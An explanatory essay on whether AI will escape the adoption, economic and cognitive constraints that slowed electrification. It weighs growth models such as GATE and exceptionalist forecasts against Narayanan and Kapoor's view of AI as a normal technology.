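# Is AI Exempt from Ordinary Economic and Technological Constraints?

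## The ordinary constraints, and what it would mean for AI to escape them

Economists often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with steam power, electricity and the computer. Each of those technologies took decades to change how most people work. Some people expect AI to break that pattern, either by spreading much faster or by removing the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Others think AI may matter as much as electricity did but will still meet the same obstacles. The dispute matters for policy because a government would plan differently for an economy that doubles every three years than for one that doubles every thirty.

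Steam, electricity and the computer are general-purpose technologies: most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who called such technologies "enabling" because they open up opportunities but people still have to work out the solutions. Somebody had to design a better factory around the electric motor, for example. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judges that AI is probably a general-purpose technology too.

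The limits on such a technology fall into three families: adoption, economics and cognition.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it well. It is slow in large part because those changes take time. A firm can buy a software licence in an afternoon and then spend years rewriting jobs, contracts and approval chains around it. The economic historian Paul David (2000) argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology requires new plant, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and even habits of mind, and that these take decades to develop.

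Economic limits apply even when everyone is eager to adopt a technology. A bottleneck is a task or input that nobody can speed up, so it limits the output of everything that depends on it. If AI eliminates nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour, and no further improvement in the AI will shorten it. The growth economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Diminishing returns also limit the gains, since a worker's tenth machine adds less than the first.

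AI also faces a financial constraint. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Automation itself could limit those profits. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes how very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, which could shrink the consumer market and deprive AI innovation of its returns.

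Cognition covers the problems that more thinking does not solve. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Even a brilliant gambler loses over time at a fair roulette wheel. Better reasoning also helps little where nobody has collected the relevant data. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that much valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, from drug testing to economic policy, and that societies probably will not let anyone scale those up quickly.

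The three families of constraints overlap. Drug trials are slow because bodies take time to respond, but also because regulators require them and someone has to pay for them. Keeping the families separate is still useful, because an argument that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others. Cheap AI labour might end a shortage of engineers without shortening a five-year drug trial.

### How electricity took forty years

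In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David's reply, *Computer and Dynamo*, gives the standard historical case. It argues that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within two or three years. But the motors' share of mechanical power in US manufacturing was still well under half of one percent at the end of the 1880s, and it rose to only about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. Steam engines provided around 80 percent of capacity at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity's share didn't pass 50 percent until around 1920, and it reached nearly 80 percent by 1929.

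Productivity took just as long to respond. The measure that matters here is total factor productivity, the growth in output that using more labour or capital does not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent, labour grows by 1.5 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital and labour then each account for one point of output growth, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. This subtraction is also useful for AI, because building a data centre raises GDP whether or not it makes anyone more productive. The IMF (2026) cautions that GDP data therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution, while missing the productivity gains that spill over elsewhere.

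David and Wright report that US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The surge began 38 years after Edison's stations, which is why people usually cite "forty years".

The reason lies in how factories used power. A steam factory had one big engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and gears connected the shaft to every machine, sometimes through the ceiling to the floors above, so the engine had to run even when only one machine was needed. Owners could switch to electricity by replacing the engine with a motor. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that the savings often disappointed them, and that until about 1910 many owners considered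 electricity but chose steam.

A later arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of related machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Firms often just added these motors to their existing equipment. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Cheaper energy accounted for a fairly small part of these gains. Power now travelled by wire, so machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Factories could be single-storey and lightly built, because the walls no longer had to support heavy overhead machinery. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the rest.

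The delay in switching factories from steam to electricity was a matter of economics as much as adoption, and owners may have had good reason to wait. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that replacing a steam-era plant that still worked was unprofitable. Someone also had to work out the details of the new design for many kinds of factory in many places, which meant training a pool of experienced architects and engineers.

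Some of the delay had other causes. The main technical components of a universal electricity supply system were in place only around 1902 or 1903. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year in the decade before that, by 6.8 percent a year over the following decade, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. Measured from 1903, the productivity surge took about sixteen years to arrive. Labour markets mattered as well. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to expensive labour and the new kind of factory arriving together, and they say a purely technological explanation is inadequate.

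David thought the analogy showed that disappointment with computers was premature in 1990. He did not think it proved that a surge must come, let alone that a later technology would follow the dynamo's timetable.

### Spreading faster, or escaping the limits

The weak version of the claim that AI is an exception is that it spreads faster than earlier technologies did. The strong version is that it removes the constraints themselves, for instance by supplying scarce labour or by doing the reorganising and research that used to require people.

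A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Kishtainy comes close to accepting only the weak claim. He thinks AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, without necessarily matching the most optimistic growth projections. Accepting only the strong claim is odder but coherent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI systems able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up economic growth about tenfold. Their argument is conditional and doesn't depend on how quickly offices adopted chatbots, so someone could think today's adoption is slow and still expect AI to escape the constraints once it can do nearly all the work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the strong claim and doubt even the weak one.

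Neither claim is the same as a belief in rapid technical progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what AI can do, its deployment, and the transformation of society. It describes "economic skeptics" who can expect human-level AI soon and still expect the economy to change slowly.

Testing the weak claim requires a benchmark, and in an earlier debate about computers, the answer depended on which benchmark was used. Electric motors took 25 years to go from roughly 0.5 to 38 percent of mechanical drive in US factories. Computers took about 18 years to make the same climb as a share of the services that business equipment provides. By that measure, computers spread faster. David objected that the better comparison was with the smaller motors that drove individual tools and machines, since those were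 what raised productivity. Their share grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, almost the same as the computer's 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997.

Fast adoption also doesn't guarantee an equally fast rise in productivity. British factories began to electrify in earnest after the First World War. They seem to have done so faster than American ones, and had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. They could copy a system that others had already debugged. Yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, far short of the American surge. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling and management.

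### What a growth rate means

Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that estimates of AI's effect on growth range from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year to total growth above 20 percent. Percentages like these are hard to picture. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into a growth rate. If income reaches *m* times its present level after *n* years, the annual growth rate is *m*^(1/*n*) − 1. Doubling income in 15 years therefore takes growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes about 16.6 percent.

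| Annual growth | Years to double | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The top row is roughly how fast the United States has grown for 150 years, according to Jones. The bottom row is what people in this debate call explosive growth, usually 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, sets the threshold at 30 percent, which would double world output every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30.

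US growth reached around 5 percent a year in the late 1990s, as broadband spread, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The "extreme" case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is about 15 percent a year, which the Bennett School likens to China's long boom. If anything, that comparison understates how extreme 15 percent would be, since China's official growth averaged no more than about 10 percent a year over its boom decades, and China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

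If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent.

It also matters whether a technology raises the level of income once or keeps raising it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of a one-off gain. Productivity grew faster while bulbs were spreading, and the effect faded once everyone had them. Suppose AI will eventually make an economy 50 percent richer than it would otherwise be. That would add about one percentage point to annual growth if the gain were spread over forty years, or about four points if it came within ten, after which the boost would end. So growth could be remarkably fast for a decade even if only the weak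 claim is true. Lasting double-digit growth would require something much nearer the strong claim. Moll and Imas grant that this is possible in theory. If machines can replace labour throughout the economy, labour stops being the bottleneck, diminishing returns weaken or vanish, and growth explodes in an ordinary textbook model. They doubt whether the real economy will meet the model's assumptions.

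Opinion falls into roughly four camps. The exceptionalist view, a label used more by critics than by those who hold it, is that AI will escape the limits that slowed or bounded earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, powerful but with effects that will move at the pace of human and institutional change, as electricity's did. Some economists, including Jones as well as Moll and Imas, expect AI's abilities to keep advancing very fast but economic growth to rise only moderately. Moll and Imas suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year for the next 10 to 15 years. Some critics distrust the whole premise and see a financial bubble, in which investment has run far ahead of any likely profit, or an ideology that flatters the people building the technology.

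## The case that AI breaks the historical pattern

The electric motor made workers more productive, but factories still had to hire them. Most people who hold the exceptionalist view start from the idea that AI might do the workers' jobs outright. If it can, anyone who can pay for enough computers could have as much labor as they want.

The best-known early statements of this view are two essays from 2024, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, then published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026)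 found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a July update raised that figure to about 75 percent. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, which the forecasters want them to do.

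The economic argument doesn't require a date that early. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who left the research group Epoch AI to found a company that aims to automate work, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expected human-level AI in 2045 or later. They doubted that AI would set off a runaway acceleration of its own development, but they still expected explosive economic growth.

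### Labour that can be manufactured

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity. The exponent *a* is the weight on capital, typically about one third. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of only 26 percent, but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. If people keep adding machines, replacement eventually takes up everything they invest. Growth then stops unless A or L increases, and L increases slowly because children take a long time to raise.

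Now let machines supply the labour, with each unit of capital providing *b* units of it, so that L = bK. Substituting this into the formula gives:

Y = A K^a (bK)^(1−a) = A b^(1−a) K

The exponents on K now add up to one, so output is proportional to capital and diminishing returns have gone. Textbooks call this the AK model. They usually fold everything in front of K into a single A, which here means output per unit of capital, and write:

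growth = sA − depreciation

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest.

Full automation needs rising capital productivity to produce explosive growth. Even with every job automated, growth is limited by how much machines produce and how much of that output is invested in more machines. With a saving rate of 25 percent, output equal to one third of capital, and 5 percent depreciation, growth is 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05, or about 3.3 percent a year, which is respectable but far from explosive. If output per unit of capital doubles, growth rises to about 11.7 percent. Growth of 30 percent would take 4.2 times the initial output per unit of capital, or 2.1 times if people also saved half their income.

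The exponentialists' answer is that *b* can rise. With *a* at one third, a 4.2-fold increase in output per unit of capital requires each dollar of machinery to supply about 8.6 times as much labour. Computing has made gains on that scale before. *GATE*, a growth model by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), starts with computation per dollar improving by 27.5 percent a year and the efficiency of AI software by 70 percent. If both rates held, a dollar would buy 8.6 times as much AI labour in under three years. But both would slow as further gains became harder to find, and neither is much of a guide to the price of a robot that can lay bricks.

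Growth could also accelerate through ideas. In Clancy and Besiroglu's spring 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu draws on the economist Paul Romer's observation that an idea doesn't wear out or get crowded when more people use it. Doubling all the workers and machines would double output even if nobody had a new idea. But some of the extra workers would be researchers, and everyone could use their discoveries, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

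Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of workers and machines also brings discoveries worth another 20 percent of output. In the example above, growth would go from 3.3 percent to 5 percent after the first doubling, then to 7, 9.4 and 12.3 percent after the next three, and each doubling would take less time than the one before. Human populations can't grow fast enough to drive this loop quickly, but a population of AI workers might. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts these increasing returns first among three drivers of explosive growth. The others are the speed at which an AI workforce could expand and the jump in output from automating many tasks within a short period.

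Much of this is conventional economics. Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the debate, acknowledges in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that some "pretty mainstream" growth models imply the claim. He doubts that those models can be trusted so far outside the conditions they were built for, and he expects the tasks that AI can't do to hold back the rest. Besiroglu replies that a few such tasks wouldn't be enough. He thinks a sceptic has to show that roughly a quarter or more of all tasks will resist automation, and that automating the others will take about a century.

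### Growth has sped up before

Besiroglu argues that economic growth rates have risen tenfold before, although such a rise sounds absurd to people used to 2 percent. Farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial societies grew much faster than farming ones. He adds that several East Asian economies have had double-digit growth, but only while catching up with richer countries.

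Whether two episodes, the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution, make a trend is disputed. One reading, which Besiroglu associates with the economist Michael Kremer, is that they belong to a single long acceleration in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The other is that they were separate events with separate causes, in which case we can infer very little from them about whether or when a third might come. Figures for ancient output are too rough to settle the matter. The answer also depends on what caused the Industrial Revolution, which Besiroglu discusses in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

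The past century fits the trend reading poorly. Clancy points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed daily life while US growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers a way to reconcile this with the longer record. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, and so more inventors. That link broke when richer families began having fewer children, though technology kept improving. AI could restore the link, since extra output can buy more chips to run AI systems that do the inventing.

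If the acceleration stopped because labour stopped growing along with output, then history gives reason to expect a new acceleration only if AI can replace labour. The historical argument therefore isn't independent support for the manufactured-labour argument, because it relies on the same premise. On its own, it does make explosive growth hard to dismiss as unthinkable, and Clancy accepts that much. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that growth reaches at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more once AI is deployed throughout the economy, while Besiroglu gives 65 percent if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy notes that ten years of 20 percent annual growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the old rate.

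### AI that does its own integration

Redesigning the factory was the slow part of electrification, but exceptionalists reply that sufficiently capable AI could do the redesigning. A firm doesn't have to reorganise before a good new employee can start reading its files, asking colleagues questions, and picking up unwritten habits. AI that could learn in the same way would do much of the work of reorganising the firm. Aschenbrenner called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" and thought it might arrive while companies were still struggling to integrate weaker models, so much of the economic gain could come suddenly.

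A new company staffed largely by AI would have no old approval chains to dismantle. If it could undercut its rivals, its industry would change even if existing firms did not. This is probably the best response to examples of slow-moving corporations, but it is weaker for hospitals, power grids and other businesses that require a licence to enter.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to more cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, which still rely on decades-old statistical methods for many predictions about individuals. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to buy anything. They could do so because a chatbot is general and somewhat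 human-like, which lets a doctor describe a treatment plan and ask what is missing, much as she would ask a colleague. On an Epoch AI podcast about the world in 2040, a speaker likewise described AI's spread as "extraordinarily fast" and said the expected roadblocks had not appeared so far.

But a doctor who checks her plan with a chatbot still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments, billing and liability rules. In David's terms, she has fitted a motor to the old machinery. The figure shows that individuals will take up AI without permission, but it doesn't show that organisations will restructure any faster than before.

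Today's adoption is also difficult to use as evidence. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, suggested that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption for what the models can't do yet, when taking on an AI should be much easier than hiring a person. If he is right, slow adoption now is weak evidence of how fast a truly capable system would spread, and by the same reasoning so is fast adoption of today's chatbots. The claim that AI will remove the barriers to adoption is mostly a prediction about systems with abilities that current ones lack, above all the ability to learn a job by doing it.

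Regulation would remain a barrier even if AI were good at integration. Besiroglu argues that the economic gains would be large enough to change the politics. A rule that slightly slows a country's growth can last for decades, but one that kept the country from multiplying its output would face enormous pressure, and falling training costs would make restrictions harder to enforce. He also raises a grimmer possibility, that workers whose labour had lost its value would also lose political influence, leaving the people who profit from AI to shape the rules. Clancy calls much of this speculative. These political predictions assume that AI is already extremely powerful, so they don't explain how it would overcome the rules that limit it before then.

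The AI Futures Project grants that factories and robots face more barriers than office work does, but its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and above all on AI companies using AI to speed up their own research. Those companies are lightly regulated and already use their newest models, so slow adoption by a typical insurer or hospital hardly affects the forecast.

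### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI built GATE to model how investment, AI ability and economic growth reinforce one another. In the model, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computation available after accounting for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to perform a larger share of the economy's tasks and allows people to run more "digital workers" on each of those tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The model assumes that a single planner makes every spending decision to give households the best possible stream of consumption over time.

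The tasks depend on one another, so abundant AI labour in one place can't fully make up for scarce human labour elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. GATE's default is about 0.6, so the model does include bottlenecks.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report simulations in which annual growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent when somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks are automated. They then added several obstacles at once: displaced workers could never move to other tasks, AI developers undervalued the returns to research, and investors saw an even chance that automation would stall at 30 percent of tasks. The model still produced 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks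 automated, and explosive growth at around full automation.

The 30 percent figure is easy to misread. With GATE's default settings, suppose AI could supply unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks and every displaced worker moved to the others. Total effective labour would then rise by a factor of 1/(1−f)^2.54:

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour, compared with none automated |
| --- | --- |
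| 30% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times |
| 75% | 34 times |

If the capital stock merely kept pace, output would rise by the same factors. An economy growing at 20 percent a year becomes 2.5 times larger in five years, so automating 30 percent of tasks and then stopping would bring only a few years of very fast growth. Growth in the model stays fast because automation keeps advancing, and the gains become much larger as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. This arithmetic is consistent with Besiroglu's claim that output could rise ten- or a hundredfold while humans still do a quarter of tasks. The projected growth therefore depends mostly on the speed of automation, which GATE derives from some very uncertain inputs.

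GATE's inputs include the computation needed to train AI that can do every task. The default, about 10^36.5 operations, comes from earlier work that reasoned partly from the human brain, and GATE allows anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Another input is the elasticity, or how easily one task makes up for another. GATE takes it from studies of how easily machines replace workers across whole economies, which isn't quite the same thing. GATE also treats physical and mental tasks alike, so it doesn't model the separate problem of building robots, and it leaves out shortages of training data.

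More important for this question, GATE doesn't model the slow process of adoption. Its planner uses AI wherever it is capable and worth the cost. The results are therefore conditional on capable AI removing the barriers to adoption. Readers who already believe it would can treat them as a forecast, but the results can't help decide whether that belief is right.

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model's default settings imply world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 65 times what the five largest US technology firms spent on all capital investment that year. The investment figure is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is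 investing too little, but they allow that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given the size of the gap.

Some omissions instead lower GATE's growth estimates. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so its AI workers never invent a better drug or a cheaper battery. This rules out the increasing returns that Besiroglu's argument depends on, and growth in models of this kind tends to level off after full automation, as the AK formula would suggest. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

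### The limits Amodei accepts

Much of the argument in Amodei's 2024 essay is about constraints, although he is sometimes cast as the purest exceptionalist. In the passage that Marginal Revolution excerpted in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Similarly, he suggests asking what runs short when there is a great deal of intelligence.

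*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, sets out his five answers. Experiments take time because cells divide and machines move at limited speeds. Some questions need data that nobody has collected. Some systems are too complex to predict or control well, no matter how intelligent the person trying is. People and their institutions hinder progress through laws and reluctance to change. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits.

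He doesn't treat all of these as fixed. He expects the other factors to hold intelligence back severely at first, but thinks intelligence will get around many of them over time. Besiroglu gives the example of engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it explode and spend a year on the next design. They could instead launch dozens of different designs at once, which would waste a lot of rockets but save years. Experiments that must build on one another's results are harder to speed up this way, and Amodei thinks a cure for cancer may take some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Even so, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a roughly tenfold speed-up that already accounts for these limits. Critics dispute that figure.

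He thought AI would probably come to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine because the resulting intelligence would run into the same shortages. In February 2026 he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He still disagreed with Patel about diffusion, arguing that an AI company has to sell its product to each customer, which takes time even when the product works.

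## The case that AI is a normal technology

Amodei treats the slow work of selling AI to each customer as friction on the way to an enormous change. Narayanan and Kapoor think this friction will determine how quickly the change happens. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They also use "normal" to recommend treating AI as a tool, which they think people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

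### From a new method to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example from law. The next large language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into individual use and organisational change because a lawyer can learn a tool long before her firm works out how to charge for work that used to take a week.

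Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, sets out what happens at each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps people | Unreliability, last-mile problems, waiting for users' feedback |
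| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Herding has hurt AI research before. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this may describe AI now, but they say their argument holds even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

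AI products can fail even when their methods look sound. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Epic had in effect tested the tool with information that is available only after a doctor suspects an infection. Mistakes like this are hard to spot in a complex model, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly.

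*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, gives an example of early adoption. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. But the example also supports the opposite case, because a better product removed the learning curve almost immediately. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to the thinking model automatically.

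A product update could not do the same for air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Progress at this stage depends on many parties agreeing to change at once, or on reforming an institution that resists change. Much of the delay in electrification also happened at this stage.

*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, stresses that the early stages in this chain also need lessons that only the later ones can supply. Waymo's driverless cars, for instance, once crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Engineers tend to learn about such problems by putting cars on the road, so slow deployment of one product also delays the next.

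### Why general methods don't remove the need for products

Narayanan and Kapoor use what they call the ladder of generality to answer the obvious objection that AI is becoming so general that nobody will need to build separate products. On each rung, a programmer can get a computer to do a new task with less effort, and more tasks become possible. Programmers once had to devise the logic for every task. With machine learning, they only had to collect examples. Large language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. At the top of the ladder, people imagine artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any job without further development.

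Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell how many steps remain on the way to general AI. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards that goal in two months. AI methods have also become more general faster than products have become easier to build. Social media companies use increasingly general models to choose what people see, but these models still need roughly a million lines of hand-written code around them.

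That last example is out of date, because AI now writes a great deal of code. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the report with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the report as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The prompt's length also fits the 2025 essay's prediction that people will spend more of their time specifying what they want as AI does more of the work.

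A harder problem is the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. A system that succeeds once in a demonstration may still fail too often for a business, which needs it to work nearly every time. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and never catches its own mistakes. It will finish a 100-step job without error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure rises to 90 percent.

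How quickly developers can close the gap depends on how much harm mistakes do. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. But this has taken more than two decades because a failure can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable tasks fall between these cases. A botched travel booking isn't deadly, but it costs enough that companies can't let an agent learn by botching thousands of them.

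Much of what an agent would need to learn isn't written down. Employees know which supplier is always late and whose approval really matters, and an AI can't learn these things by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn such tacit knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, because firms may be unwilling or legally unable to share sensitive data. Exceptionalists can reply that once an AI has learned one firm's habits, the firm can copy it as often as it likes, which it could never do with an experienced employee. This is only a partial answer, because the firm's competitors would still have to start from scratch.

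Experiments on people are slow because people have to live through them. Someone has to live under an economic policy while economists test it, and that burden has little to do with how clever the experimenter is.

### What exams leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor think exam results, which people often use to judge AI's progress, are misleading. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass. But the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and too little to practical skills that are hard to test on a computer. Psychologists would say it lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure what people take it to measure.

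Benchmarks systematically favour the tasks that matter less, because those are easier to score. Anyone can check whether an AI has sorted legal requests into the right categories, since each has a correct answer. Automating the writing of legal filings would change the profession far more, but there is no simple way to score a filing because good lawyers disagree about how to argue a case. This bias carries over to forecasts. On the site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

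Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure how much a product helps the professionals who use it than rely on exam scores. In 2025 they said such studies usually found modest benefits, with AI assisting people more than replacing them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the benefit they reported is out of date. Their objection to exams still holds, because the best-known scores of stronger models also come from tasks that are easy to mark.

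### Limits outside the machine

Some of these obstacles would shrink if AI improved. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that rewrites its own code, for example, still needs a hospital's permission to see patient records.

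"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI's power depends heavily on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

AI is also arriving in workplaces where earlier software has already made the easy gains. The work that remains slow is often slow because of regulation or another outside constraint. In competitive fields, productivity gains can even cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file three times as many motions, the court has more to read to decide the same case.

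Radiology is their most striking case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that the profession is instead projected to grow for decades, and that nobody has explained this by identifying something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case AI could match a worker at every task and still be unable to replace her.

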